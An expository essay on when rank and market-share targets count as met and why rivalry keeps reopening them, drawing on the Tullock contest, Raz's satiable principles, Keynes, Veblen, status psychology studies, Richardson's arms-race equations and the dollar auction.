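# When a rank or market-share target counts as met, and why competition can keep it from staying met

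## What rank and share targets ask for

Organizations often set goals by comparison with rivals. A *rank target* is a goal of holding a given place in an ordering, such as first by sales. A *share target* is a goal of holding at least a given fraction of a total, such as 40% of a market. A firm whose rivals stand still can reach first place and stop, though people often call such goals insatiable. If firms with these goals never seem to rest, the reason may be rivals' responses, doubt about the future, or the habit of raising a target once it is met, rather than the wording of the goal. The reason also matters to anyone who gives a target to an organization in which AI systems make most of the decisions, because it affects whether those systems would ever stop seeking more.

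### Two firms and one market

Suppose firms A and B split a market in proportion to what they spend on winning customers. If A spends *a* and B spends *b*, A's share is *a*/(*a* + *b*). If A spends 60 and B spends 40, A holds 60% of the market, and it still holds 60% if both double their spending.

Marketing researchers have used this rule for decades. Little and Bell (1973), in *Assumptions for a Market Share Theorem*, derived it using attraction, their term for a customer group's inclination toward a seller. They assumed that attraction is never negative, that the attractions of several sellers add up, that sellers with equal attraction have equal shares, and that share varies continuously with attraction. Shares must also sum to 1, so *k* equally attractive sellers hold 1/*k* each. Any *r* of them together hold *r*/*k*, and continuity extends the result to values between these fractions,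 so a seller's share must equal its attraction divided by total attraction. Bell, Keeney and Little (1974), in *A Market Share Theorem*, reached the same formula by assuming that when a competitor gains attraction, the effect on a seller's share doesn't depend on which competitor it is. They warned against treating attraction as advertising alone, because price, reputation and service also draw customers. "Spending" in the example stands for all of these.

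Economists who study contests call this formula the Tullock contest. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) lists R&D races, advertising and elections among its uses. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) calls it well suited to market competition, where extra spending always raises a firm's share, but by less each time. If B spends 100, A gains ten percentage points of share by raising its spending from 100 to 150, but less than half a point by raising it from 900 to 950.

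### Absolute goals and four relative ones

Whether a party meets an absolute goal, such as selling 1,000 cars, depends only on what it achieves itself. A relative goal also depends on how rivals do. The difference is in what counts as success, not how hard it is to achieve. Rivals make it harder to sell 1,000 cars too, and Little and Bell point out that in a market of fixed size no seller's sales can be independent of its competitors' attraction. But a firm that has sold 1,000 cars has met its goal even if a rival has sold 5,000. When the whole market grows, a firm can also meet an absolute goal without meeting a relative one. Bell and colleagues suggest modelling the market's size as a function of total attraction. In such a model, A and B could both double their spending and sell more without either gaining share.

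Relative goals differ among themselves in whether they name a stopping point. Here are four that A might have, with B's spending at 100.

| A's target | What it requires | Least that A must spend |
|---|---|---|
| Rank: first place | *a* greater than *b* | just over 100 |
| Share: at least 40% | *a* at least two thirds of *b* | about 67 |
| Fixed lead: 20 percentage points ahead | *a* at least 1.5 times *b* | 150 |
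| Greatest possible lead | no level named | no amount is enough |

A rank target is winner-take-all, even though market share varies continuously. A misses the target at 49.9%, meets it at 50.1%, and gets no further credit for reaching 80%. Share and fixed-lead targets also have a threshold that A either has or hasn't crossed.

A *lead-maximizing target*, which asks for the greatest possible lead, has no such line. If A spends 900 it leads by 80 points, at 1,900 it leads by 90, and at 9,900 by 98. As long as B spends anything at all, A's share stays below 100%, and a slightly larger lead is always possible. Only if B leaves the market does A hold all of it, and then its lead in share points can't grow, though a lead counted in units sold still could. A will also run out of money at some point, which stops it from spending more but doesn't meet the target.

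### Satiable and insatiable

The philosopher Joseph Raz distinguished satiable from insatiable principles in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Principles are satiable if "the demands the principles impose can be perfectly met" (quoted in Huseby 2017, *Sufficient Autonomy and Satiable Reasons*). Once someone has met those demands, nothing that happens or might have happened would satisfy the principles to a higher degree. An insatiable principle always leaves room for more. Edward (2022) reports in *Can Raz consistently suppose that fundamental moral principles are satiable?* that Raz thought the principle of making people happy was satiable and the principle of maximizing pleasure was insatiable, and that he criticized utilitarians for interpreting the happiness principle in terms of maximizing pleasure. A manager makes the same kind of mistake by treating the target "be first" as a demand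 for the widest possible margin.

A has spent its whole budget and cannot widen its lead. With another 100 to spend it would have done so, and under Raz's clause about what might have happened, this means it has not perfectly met a target of maximizing its lead. For a firm with a 60% share and a target of 60%, another 100 would not have fulfilled the target any further.

In discussing personal autonomy, Huseby distinguishes satiable goods from satiable principles. A person can always have more options to choose from, so there may be no such thing as full autonomy. But a principle that people should have *enough* autonomy is satiable if someone specifies how much is enough. Similarly, a lead over rivals can nearly always grow, but a target of a 20-point lead is fully met at 20 points.

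A target is harder to classify when the state that would fulfil it is clear but nobody can reach it. "Hold 100% of the market" is one such target if B never leaves. Edward raises a similar difficulty against Raz. Raz later discussed a lifeguard who can save three drowning people or two others, but not all five. He argued that the lifeguard has reason to save all five and should therefore get as close to that as possible by saving the three. Edward replies that anyone who accepts impossible demands of this sort must be open to insatiable ones at the foundation of morality. Impossible and insatiable demands are different, but they affect a firm's behavior in much the same way. If A tries to get as close to 100% as it can, it will act like a lead maximizer. So it is safer to call a goal *satiable* only when some attainable state fulfils it completely.

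A goal set below the maximum can still be insatiable. *Satisficing* means aiming for enough rather than the most. *Satisficing and Substantive Values* (2014) distinguishes an absolute kind, which requires nothing further above a threshold, from a comparative kind, which requires a reasonable percentage of the largest improvement an agent can make. "Comparative" refers to the agent's own possibilities, not to rivals. A firm told each year to take half of whatever share it could gain has a modest instruction, but the instruction still applies however large the firm becomes.

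### The time clause

A target also needs a date or a period, and a small change in that wording can change whether a firm has met it. Suppose A's share is 45% for three quarters and 55% in the fourth. A is first at year end but not in every quarter. If its share is instead 56%, 54%, 53% and 51%, A is first in every quarter but loses share all year. A firm that climbs from 20% to 25% gains share without coming near first place.

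The target "be first at year end" is settled on 31 December, and nothing B does in January can change the result. If "be first every quarter" has no final date, A fails it permanently as soon as it misses first place in one quarter. Until then, A can only have met it so far, because there is always another quarter to come. Adding "for the next five years" gives the target an end date by which A can complete it.

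A target of "gain share every year" is limited by the 100% ceiling. If A starts at 40% and must gain at least one point a year, it can meet the target for at most sixty years, and the last gain requires B to drop out. The cost of each point rises long before then. If B keeps spending 100, A must spend about 3 more to go from 40% to 41%, about 111 more to go from 90% to 91%, and 5,000 more to go from 98% to 99%. The target is impossible to meet forever only because each gain has a minimum size. A firm that gained 10 points, then 5, then 2.5 and so on would gain share every year and never pass 60%. In practice there is a minimum, because firms report shares to a decimal place or two, and a gain too small to show in the figures would hardly count.

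### One party's success and everyone's

"Can the target be met?" may mean three things: whether one party can meet its target now, whether it can keep meeting it, or whether all the parties can meet theirs at the same time. Targets that all the parties can meet at the same time are *jointly satisfiable*.

Firms can all meet their share targets only if the minimum shares they want add up to no more than 100%, so three firms cannot each hold 40% of a market, though two can. If A and B are the only firms and both want at least 40%, any split from 40–60 to 60–40 satisfies both. If both want at least 60%, no split does, and they can keep raising their spending as each tries to reach its target. Barring ties, only one firm can rank first on a given measure, although A could be first by sales while B is first by profit. If both firms aim to gain share every year, they cannot both succeed even in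 the first year, because in a two-firm market one firm's gain is the other's loss.

The three questions can have different answers in the same market. Suppose A and B both want 60%, but B can never spend more than 100. A can meet its target by spending 150, and can keep meeting it for as long as it can sustain that spending, even though the two targets are incompatible. If both want only 40%, they can both succeed, but B can still meet its target by taking 70%, which would leave A short of its own.

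In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch studied the case where not everyone can succeed and introduced the term *positional goods*. He gave no succinct definition, but *What is a positional good?* (Tyssedal, 2025) reconstructs one. It defines positional goods as scarce goods whose supply is fixed or nearly fixed, at least without a loss of quality and at least in the short or medium term. Examples include Old Master paintings and leadership jobs. First place in a market fits this definition, and so does market share, which totals 100 percent however much the market grows. Tyssedal quotes the economist Robert Frank's observation that the top places in any ranking are "fixed inescapably by the laws of simple arithmetic".

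Frank uses "positional good" differently, for a good whose value depends heavily on how it compares with others in its category. The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift use it for goods whose value to their holders depends on the holders' place in the distribution. The choice of definition affects what seems to drive the competition. Under Frank's definition, competition grows out of comparison, but Hirsch's doesn't require people to care about comparison. Tyssedal gives the example of the foreshore, which people want because it gives access to the sea and which is in limited supply. Similarly, two firms with no interest in prestige would still compete for first place if, say, the largest seller got better terms from suppliers. Hirsch called this kind of competition zero-sum. Tyssedal objects that the description is exact only where supply is absolutely fixed, but the supply of market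 shares and first places is fixed in this way.

According to the abstract of Hirsch's *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, a chapter of the same book, no amount of growth can satiate the desires for distinction, exclusive access and leadership positions. This follows from the fixed supply if it means everybody's desires taken together, but it doesn't follow that the person who gets the leadership position goes on wanting more of it. *Progress on Tiptoe* (1977), a review of Hirsch in The Harvard Crimson, compares the problem to a man in a circus crowd who stands on tiptoe for a better view, until everyone else does the same. He had the view he wanted until the others copied him.

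### Where the market ends

Every share and rank so far depends on which firms are counted as part of the market. If A spends 60 and B spends 40, A ranks first with 60%. Adding firm C, which spends 100 on a similar product, moves A to second place with 30%, though no firm has changed its spending. Redrawing the market's boundary can also make incompatible targets compatible. A and B cannot both hold 60% of the vehicle market, but A could hold 60% of sports cars and B 60% of vans. There may be no single right level at which to define the market. Bell and colleagues note that radios, television sets and stereo systems are separate product classes that also compete for the same consumers.

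A US court had to draw such a line in November 2025, when Judge James Boasberg ruled that the Federal Trade Commission had failed to prove that Meta held a monopoly. The commission's market contained Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and the small network MeWe (SpaceDaily). The court added TikTok and YouTube (Weil, *FTC Loses Challenge to Meta's Instagram and WhatsApp Deals*, 2025), which put Meta's share of total time spent on the apps below half (Bloomberg Government, *Meta Wins FTC Antitrust Trial Over Instagram, WhatsApp Deals*). Boasberg conceded that including YouTube was debatable, but he found no monopoly without it either (quoted in Tech Policy Press, *Key Excerpts Meta Wins Bout With FTC Over Instagram, WhatsApp Deals*). The commission also had to show monopoly power at the time of the ruling, not in December 2020, when it filed its complaint (A&O Shearman, *Meta “Holds No Monopoly”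 And Defeats FTC Antitrust Lawsuit*).

Boasberg could check the market's boundary against evidence of how people use the apps. A firm that sets its own target can draw the boundary wherever it likes and change it later, as General Electric did when it redefined its markets.

### Static and dynamic competition

*Static competition* is a comparison in which rivals' positions stay fixed while one party acts. In *dynamic competition*, rivals respond, improve, enter or leave over time. The law firm Skadden relies on this contrast in *FTC Loses Retroactive Merger Challenge* (2025), which advises companies facing antitrust review to gather evidence that static or backward-looking shares do not predict future competition. Defendants gain from that argument, but a share figure does not determine future competition. The proportional rule has the same limit, because it calculates both firms' shares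 from their spending but does not predict what B will spend next. Little and Bell describe their result as mathematical rules of the game, not as a finding about how markets behave.

Under static competition, A reaches 60% by spending 150 against B's 100, and needs to do nothing more to meet its target. Under dynamic competition, spending 150 gives A 60% only while B stays at 100. If B also raises its spending to 150, A falls back to 50%, even though neither its spending nor the wording of its target has changed.

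## Whether first place satisfies when rivals stand still

A lost its 60% share and had to start again because B raised its spending to 150. Some economists have made the stronger claim that the wish to be ahead of others is insatiable by nature. If so, A should go on wanting more even if B never moves. The *frozen-rival test* of this claim is whether a party would stop if its rivals' positions never changed again.

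### Keynes's reason

Keynes (1930), in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, predicted that humanity could solve its economic problem, the struggle for subsistence, within a hundred years. He answered the objection that human needs have no limit by dividing them into absolute needs, which people feel whatever the situation of others, and relative needs, which people feel only if satisfying them puts them above others. Keynes thought absolute needs could be satisfied, in the sense that people would prefer to put their further energies into something else. Relative needs "may indeed be insatiable", because "the higher the general level, the higher still are they".

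An argument from this remark to the insatiability of relative goals has four steps:

1. People with a relative need want to stand above others, however well off they already are.
2. The higher others stand, the more it takes to stand above them.
3. Others keep rising, or someone always stands higher.
4. So no achievement satisfies a relative need for good.

By Keynes's definition, relative needs grow as the general level rises. Someone who needs one and a half times the general level needs 150 when that level is 100, and 300 when it is 200. Keynes could take the rise for granted because he expected living standards to increase between four and eight times over the century he was writing about. But if the general level stays at 100, 150 remains enough. His argument explains why relative needs would grow in a growing economy, but it doesn't show that they would grow if everyone else stood still.

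*Keynes's Mistake*, a chapter of the book *How Much Is Enough*, criticizes Keynes for raising this kind of insatiability and then ignoring it. It gives two reasons to think the race never ends. The first is that nobody feels satisfied at any level of wealth, because someone will always have more. But nobody has more than the richest person. A person who overtakes one set of rivals may start to compare himself with a richer set, but if rivals stand still, someone with fifty of them has at most fifty to overtake. The second reason is that status spending escalates. When one person spends more on prestige goods, others lose status and spend more to regain it. That could go on forever, but only because the others respond.

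### The test in numbers

If B's spending stays at 100 permanently, A meets its 60% target by spending 150. The target gives A no reason either to spend another 50 or to save it, so A has reason to stop at 150 only if it has another use for the money, as nearly every firm does. A is then satisfied in Keynes's sense, because it prefers to put its further energies elsewhere.

A might still spend more than 150 to increase its profit. Suppose the whole market is worth 900 a year, before subtracting what A spends. A then makes a profit of 390 if it spends 150, 400 if it spends 200, and about 393 if it spends 250. An owner who wants profit as well as a 60% share will choose 200. A then passes its target even though B hasn't moved, but it spends the extra 50 for profit, not for the target. So the test has to be what A would do for the sake of the target alone.

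If A's target is instead to maximize its lead, it can always widen that lead a little by spending more, so it will spend all it has if it cares about nothing else. B has done nothing to provoke this, so the insatiability comes from the wording of the goal. If A also cares about money, it will give up when a slightly bigger lead isn't worth the price, without having met the target.

### Holding a position and extending it

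Some positions decay even when no rival attacks them, because customers forget a brand or its products age. Suppose A and B have market shares proportional to their stocks of goodwill. A's stock shrinks by 10% a year unless A spends to rebuild it, with each unit of spending adding one unit of goodwill, while B's stays at 100. With a stock of 150, A must spend 15 a year to keep its 60% share. If it stops, its share falls to about 57% after one year and just below 50% after four.

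So A never stops spending, even with B frozen, but the amount doesn't grow, and continued spending alone doesn't show that A's goal is insatiable. To raise its share to 70%, A would need a stock of about 233, which would take 83 more at the start and then 23 a year on upkeep. A firm that only wants to hold its position won't spend that money even when it can afford to. An observer can therefore test whether A is holding or extending its position by giving it more money and seeing whether it buys more share.

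If the target has no end date, however, A might save the extra money for future upkeep. If its savings earn 3% a year, a fund of 500 pays the yearly 15 indefinitely, and anything beyond 500 does not help A meet the target. If savings earn nothing, no fund is large enough to last indefinitely, and even 1,000 lasts only about 67 years. A could then use any amount of money without ever wanting more than 60% of the market.

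### A rival who might thaw

Now suppose B is at 100 this year, but there is a one in five chance that it will jump to 150 next year before A can react. A wants at least 60% in both years. If A stays at 150, it has a one in five chance of falling to 50%. If A goes to 225, it will hold 69% this year and at least 60% next year, even if B jumps. The extra 9 points this year are a *safety margin*, a lead beyond what the target requires, which A keeps in case B grows.

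The test assumes that B will never move and that A knows it. Going past 60% while B stands still therefore doesn't show that A fails the test, because A would have no reason to keep a margin if it knew B would never move. The size of the margin A wants depends on what B might do. A total of 225 is enough if B can never exceed 150, but if B can grow without limit, no margin removes the risk completely. This is close to the problem Hobbes saw for people who seek more power only to secure what they have.

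A also has a reason to make the freeze permanent, for instance by buying B or tying up its suppliers. A firm whose target can be satisfied may do a lot of harm before meeting it.

### What stopping would prove

If A would stop striving once it reached first place and B stood still permanently, A's target is satiable. Any endless effort by A in a real market must then have another cause, which may be B's moves, uncertainty about what B will do next, the need to maintain a position that decays, a separate motive such as profit, or a new target.

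If A wouldn't stop, the cause is less certain, because some motives for wanting more have nothing to do with rivals. *Keynes's Mistake* describes the economist Tibor Scitovsky's view that people grow bored with whatever they have and need novelty to relieve the boredom. Keynes retells a scene from *Sylvie and Bruno* in which a tailor comes to collect a debt of two thousand pounds. The debtor offers him four thousand if he waits another year, and the tailor agrees, as he has every year before, although he isn't competing with anyone.

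The test also doesn't show which goal people have, which is a question for psychology. Someone who says "I want to be first" may mean either that first place is enough or that they want to be as far ahead as possible.

### Rank or an ever larger lead

In *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), the economist Thorstein Veblen argued that people accumulate wealth mainly to rank high compared with others. In his account, those below the normal standard of their class are chronically dissatisfied, and those who reach it start straining to put "a wider and ever-widening pecuniary interval" between themselves and the average. He thought that however favourable the comparison, a person would gladly make it more favourable still.

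Veblen combined a claim about communities with a claim about individuals. He was right about communities for the same reason as Hirsch, because people can't all be ahead, even if each wants to be only slightly ahead. His claim that an individual at the top still wants a wider gap is about human nature and needs evidence. If it is true, people have lead-maximizing goals and would fail the frozen-rival test.

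In *Striving for superiority*, Anderson and Hildreth (2016) tested whether people want high status or higher status than others, where status means the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that others give them. They analysed data from 226 undergraduates, who came to the laboratory in groups of five. Participants rated one another from invented personality scores, supposedly to help choose a leader. The researchers then gave each participant invented results, which put their own status at 4 or 6 on a seven-point scale and the others' average at 4 or 6. Finally, they measured mood, satisfaction with life and self-esteem, and combined the results.

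Participants felt better when their own status was higher and when the others' status was lower. These effects accounted for about 7% and 6% of the variation in well-being, respectively. Participants with a 6 felt better when the others had 4 than when the others also had 6, though this difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .051). When everyone was equal, participants felt no better at 6 than at 4. Being ahead seems to have mattered, and the level itself hardly at all. But the experiment can't show whether participants had a rank target or wanted the largest possible lead, because it compared a tie with only one size of lead, two points.

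The second study, an online survey of 715 people, gives a little more evidence about distance. Respondents chose between two scenarios. In Scenario A, their own status was always 5 and everyone else's averaged 6. In Scenario B, everyone else's averaged 4, and the respondent's own status was one of seven values, with each respondent seeing only one.

| Own status in Scenario B | Position against the others' average of 4 | Respondents choosing B |
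|---|---|---|
| 5.00 | 1.00 above | 75% |
| 4.75 | 0.75 above | 66% |
| 4.50 | 0.50 above | 64% |
| 4.08 | 0.08 above | 53% |
| 3.67 | 0.33 below | 44% |
| 3.50 | 0.50 below | 31% |
| 3.33 | 0.67 below | 27% |

Anderson and Hildreth used these answers to estimate how much people care about relative status, on a scale from 0 (only their own level matters) to 1 (only the comparison matters). The average was 0.52, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.48 to 0.56. When they asked which scenario would make people happier, the average was 0.56. They suspected that some respondents had played down their competitiveness to avoid looking bad.

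Support for B falls gradually down the table, and the drop at the point where B stops putting respondents above the average, from 53% to 44%, is no sharper than some of the others. If people cared only about being above the average, support would hold steady until that point and then collapse. More than a quarter of respondents gave up some of their own status to be less far behind. So distance seems to matter as well as rank. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because each step down the table also lowers the respondent's own status, and that alone could make support fall gradually.

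Neither study shows that people want an ever larger lead. The widest lead in the survey was one point, and the alternative was always to trail. The researchers never offered someone who was already ahead the chance to give something up for a wider lead, which a test of Veblen's claim would require.

### Whether success feeds the wish

Success might also change what people want. Someone who wanted only to be first might get there and then want more. In that case, first place wouldn't satisfy them even if every rival stood still, though their original goal was satiable.

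The most direct support comes from *The more you have, the more you want* (2020), by the psychologists Zhechen Wang, Jolanda Jetten and Niklas Steffens. In two of their studies, which covered several countries, people of higher social class had a greater desire for wealth and status. This correlation could mean that ambitious people rise, so in two further studies the researchers manipulated how participants perceived their own class. Those in the upper-class group expressed the stronger desire. On the blog of SPSP, a society of social psychologists, the researchers proposed that wealthier people are more likely to define themselves by their wealth, and that this drives them to seek more.

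In a University of Queensland announcement (2019), Wang described the result as evidence of an "insatiable desire among the rich to amass more", which goes further than the findings. The experiments compared an upper-class group with a lower-class group at one time, so they can show that the upper-class group had a stronger desire for wealth, but not that this desire has no limit. They didn't follow people who had reached the top to see whether they ever stopped wanting more. Desire for wealth is also a poor guide to desire for rank, because a rich person may want more money for what it buys.

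Other experiments suggest the opposite. *The High Cost of Low Status* (2008) reports three by Derek Rucker and Adam Galinsky, in which people who recalled a time when someone else had power over them were willing to pay more for status symbols. The two researchers thought that buyers hoped to restore a lost sense of power. PsyPost's *Who likes bling* (2012) describes a study that likewise linked craving expensive goods to feeling low in status. If lacking status makes people want it, gaining status should reduce that desire. But these experiments measured what people would pay for certain products, while Wang and his colleagues measured a general desire for wealth and status. Power and status also differ, as Anderson, Hildreth and Howland point out in their research review, *Is the desire for status a fundamental human motive* (2015). Both results could hold, since someone who feels powerless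 may pay more for a watch and someone who feels upper-class may want a higher position.

In experiments with 321 and 596 participants, Wang, Jetten and Steffens (2022, *Restless in an Unequal World*) found that economic inequality increased the desire for wealth and status. Some of successful people's restlessness may therefore come from the society they live in rather than from their success.

Veblen thought success fails to satisfy because people get used to each new standard of wealth, which then gives them no more satisfaction than the old one did. Di Tella, de New and MacCulloch (2010) tested this in *Happiness adaptation to income and to status in an individual panel*, using surveys of 7,812 people in Germany between 1984 and 2000. People adapted to a change in income within four years, but the researchers couldn't reject the hypothesis that people don't adapt to a change in status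 at all. In the year of the change, a rise of one standard deviation in status gave people about as much happiness as a rise of half a standard deviation in income. Averaged over five years, it gave them as much as a rise of nearly three standard deviations in income.

This counts against Veblen's mechanism for rank, though it fits what he wrote about wealth. The pleasure of status may still fade, since the data may have been too noisy to show adaptation. Di Tella and colleagues also found that people on the political right adapted to status but not to income, while people on the left adapted to income but not to status. And a person can keep enjoying a position while wanting a better one. Mahadevan, Gregg and Sedikides (2018) found that people who saw their status as high had better psychological health, while people who aspired to high status had worse. Each link remained when they controlled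 for the other, so having status and wanting it are evidently separate.

People who seem to want more and more may partly be defending what they have. *The disproportion of crowd wisdom*, an analysis of Yelp reviewers, cites studies showing that people want to avoid losing status more than they want to gain it, and put more effort into keeping what they have. *Social hierarchies and social networks in humans*, a review, describes theories of status in which people first aspire to a high position and then aim to maintain it. The Queensland researchers also found that wealthy people felt their identity was more threatened when they risked losing their wealth. If the rich want more because they fear having less, they resemble A building its stock to 225 in case B moves, and they might stop if they were guaranteed that nobody could overtake them.

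A firm's written target doesn't grow the way a person's wish might. If A reaches 60% and its managers now want 70%, the old target is still met, and the firm has nothing further to achieve until they adopt a new one.

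## How rivals' responses undo a target that was met

After firm A meets its target, it may have to work to meet the same target again if firm B raises its spending, and B may have no other way to meet its own target. Whether the two firms ever stop adjusting their spending depends on how high their targets are and how much each will spend to meet them.

### Two share targets in one market

The proportional rule leads to a simple condition for when two firms with share targets stop. (The derivation is original and doesn't come from the literature.) Suppose A wants a share *s* of the market and B wants a share *t*. A's share is *a*/(*a* + *b*), so A holds *s* when it spends *s*/(1 − *s*) times as much as B. For a target of 60%, 0.6/0.4 is 1.5, which is why A had to spend 150 against B's 100. In the same way, B must spend *t*/(1 − *t*) times as much as A. Now let the firms take turns, with each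 one raising its spending to the required level whenever it has fallen short. If both keep falling short, one move by each firm multiplies their spending by

*s*/(1 − *s*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

This product exceeds 1 exactly when *st* exceeds (1 − *s*)(1 − *t*). The right-hand side expands to 1 − *s* − *t* + *st*, so the condition simplifies to *s* + *t* > 1. If the two targets add up to more than 100%, the required spending grows with each round, without limit. If they add up to 100% or less, the other firm still has at least the share it wants when one firm moves to its own target, and both stop.

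| Move | Both want 60% | A wants 60%, B wants 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Start | B spends 100 | B spends 100 |
| A's turn | A spends 150 | A spends 150 |
| B's turn | B raises its spending to 225 | B stays at 100 and holds 40% |
| A's turn | A raises its spending to 337.5 | A stays at 150 and holds 60% |
| B's turn | B raises its spending to 506.25 | B stays at 100 |

In the right-hand column, B needs to spend only about 64 to hold 30% against A's 150, and it already spends 100.

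Spending escalates faster the further the firms' combined targets exceed 100%. When both firms want 60%, spending more than doubles every two moves. When both want 51%, it takes about 17 moves to double, and when both want 50.1%, about 173. In a two-firm market, a firm that wants only to be first needs barely more than half, so two firms with rank targets may escalate very slowly, but they never reach a point where both can stop.

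Both firms in the left-hand column would pass the frozen-rival test at every step, but their spending grows without limit. Two satiable goals are therefore enough to produce endless striving if they are incompatible and each firm keeps responding.

### Richardson's arms races

The physicist Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker who served in an ambulance unit during the First World War, described rivalry between nations in much the same way. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, reviews his two equations:

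d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *αx* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *βy* + *h*

Here *x* and *y* are the two countries' levels of arms, and *k* and *l* measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms. Richardson called *α* and *β* fatigue, because they slow a country's build-up as its own stock grows. *g* and *h* stand for grievances that lead a country to arm regardless of how much the other has armed. If *αβ* is greater than *kl*, fatigue outweighs reaction and the two countries settle at fixed levels. If *kl* is greater, arms can grow exponentially on both sides.

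Smith notes that *α* can also stand for the speed at which a country moves toward the level of arms it wants. Under that reading, two firms with share targets are a special case of Richardson's model. If A closes the gap between its actual and required spending at speed *α*, and its rival does the same at speed *β*, then *k* = *αs*/(1 − *s*) and *l* = *βt*/(1 − *t*). The speeds cancel, so *kl* exceeds *αβ* exactly when *s* + *t* exceeds 1. When it does, slow reactions make spending escalate more slowly but don't stop the escalation.

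Unlike these firms, a country in Richardson's arms-race model cuts any arms beyond the level it wants. Two firms that did the same with their spending would keep cutting it toward zero if their targets were compatible and they had no grievances. A grievance term, which adds a fixed amount to the spending each firm aims for, stops the decline. Suppose A wants 60% of the market, B wants 30%, and each aims to spend 20 more than its target requires. Their spending settles at 140 and 80, which gives A about 64% and B about 36%. If both want 60%, their spending escalates anyway, and the extra 20 adds to it.

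Smith points out that among three countries, each pair may be stable while the three together are not. The same is true of three firms that each want 40% of a market, though any two of them could succeed together. If all three start at 100 and respond in turn, A must go to 133, B to 156 and C to 193, after which A needs 232. Smith also mentions Britain's policy before the First World War of keeping a fleet as large as the next two largest combined, which is a target of 50% of the three fleets' total. If either of the other two countries had wanted to match Britain, its target would have conflicted with Britain's for as long as the third country had any ships.

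There is little evidence that real arms races follow these equations. Richardson pointed to the exponential growth of military spending by the two European alliances between 1908 and 1914. But as Smith explains, spending can also grow exponentially because of pressures inside each country, such as a powerful arms industry, or because both countries are responding to a third. Most surveys of later studies find only limited evidence of stable equations of this type. India and Pakistan seemed to fit between 1962 and 1997, but the pattern apparently broke down at about the time both became nuclear powers. The model is therefore mainly useful for showing what would happen if rivals reacted mechanically.

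Smith quotes Richardson as saying that his equations show only "what people would do if they did not stop to think". In a later letter to Nature, *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?* (1951), Richardson called treating nations this way a caricature. His model in that letter also included objections to the cost of rearmament, and submissiveness, since countries arm partly to overawe possible enemies. Both can also end a race between firms, if the firms consider what they are paying.

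### When spending has to pay for itself

So far, A and B have treated their targets as orders to be carried out at any price. Suppose instead that they want only profit, and that the whole market is worth 100, so each percentage point of share brings in 1. This is the standard Tullock contest for a prize of 100. A's profit is

100 × *a*/(*a* + *b*) − *a*.

If both firms spend 25, each has half the market and earns 50 − 25 = 25. A could take 60% by spending 37.5, but its profit would fall to 22.5. Cutting its spending to 15 would also leave it with 22.5. B faces the same figures, so neither firm has a reason to change its spending. Two such firms each spend a quarter of the prize, whatever its size.

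Profit seekers also react to a rival's spending differently from firms with share targets. If B spends *b*, A makes the most profit by spending 10√*b* − *b*. This amount peaks at 25 when B spends 25, then falls to 16 when B spends 64 and to zero when B spends 100. A firm with a 60% target instead raises its spending by 1.5 for every 1 that B adds.

Now suppose A insists on 60% while B still wants only profit. Spending settles at 36 for A and 24 for B. A holds its 60% and earns 24, only 1 less than when both firms maximized profit, while B earns 16. Even if A insists on 90%, spending settles, at 81 for A and 9 for B, although A's profit falls to 9. One firm that puts its target above profit can make a market very unequal, but spending doesn't keep rising, because its rival has a reason to hold back.

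If both firms insist on 60%, each keeps raising its spending in response to the other. Starting from 25 each, A raises its spending to 37.5, B responds with 56, A with 84 and B with 127. B now spends more than the entire market is worth, so it would lose money even if it won every customer. The escalation can continue only if both firms care more about their targets than about the cost and both have money left. Once one runs out of money, the other can meet its target and stop.

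### The dollar auction

In the Tullock contest, each firm weighs all its spending against what it gets. A party that has already spent money it can't recover faces a different choice, which can lead it to pay more than a prize is worth. In *The Dollar Auction game* (1971), the economist Martin Shubik described an auction where this can happen. An auctioneer sells a dollar to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder must also pay their bid and gets nothing.

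Conversable Economist's *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (2011) explains why bidders keep going once the bids approach a dollar. Suppose A has bid 95 cents and B has bid $1. A loses 95 cents by quitting, but only 5 cents by bidding $1.05 and winning. B then has the same reason to bid $1.10. The argument also holds at higher prices. A bidder at $9.95 against $10 loses $9.95 by quitting, but only $9.05 by bidding $10.05 and winning. It owes the $9.95 either way, so it compares the extra ten cents with the dollar it might still win.

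Each bidder wants to be first, even if only by five cents, and whoever is ahead would gladly stop if the other did. Two firms that each want only first place are in the same position if they can't recover what they have spent, for instance on advertising or research. Both can keep spending even if each would be satisfied with a narrow lead.

However, bidders who calculate carefully don't have to pay too much. Ødegaard and Zheng (2017), in *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction*, worked out the equilibria of the original game, the sets of strategies from which no bidder would gain by departing at any stage. Shubik had conjectured that the auctioneer could expect to collect more than the dollar, but they proved that this happens in no equilibrium. In some equilibria, two bidders escalate until they have used up everything they could hope to gain. In others, three bidders stay in,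 with the lowest repeatedly leapfrogging the two above, and all three keep some of the gain.

So for bids to exceed a dollar on average, some bidders must miscalculate or want to win for its own sake. Shubik seems to have counted on miscalculation. According to Conversable Economist, he recommended playing the game at parties, where people don't start calculating until at least two bids are in. Bidders ordered to finish first at any price would keep raising their bids without miscalculating, since for them losing would be worse than paying any amount.

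### Races in which one side gives up

A bidder who trails in the dollar auction can take the lead with the next bid. A firm that trails in research often can't catch up that quickly, because a rival that started earlier has more experience. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, studied races between two firms in which one has a head start.

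In the simplest model, two firms compete to make a discovery, and each firm's chance of making it at any moment grows with the time it has spent on research. Neither firm can work faster than the other, so the follower can't close the gap in experience while the leader continues, though it can still get lucky and make the discovery first. Research is profitable if only one firm does it, but each firm expects to lose money if both continue from the start until the discovery.

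The firms work out who will drop out by reasoning backwards. If both carried on, the leader would be the first to have enough experience to expect to break even despite the competition. It would then certainly stay, and the follower, still expecting a loss, would have to leave. Both firms can foresee this, so the follower leaves at once rather than pay for research it would later abandon, and the leader need not fear being driven out. A firm with a tiny head start therefore wins the race, even if its rival's chance of making the discovery is almost as good.

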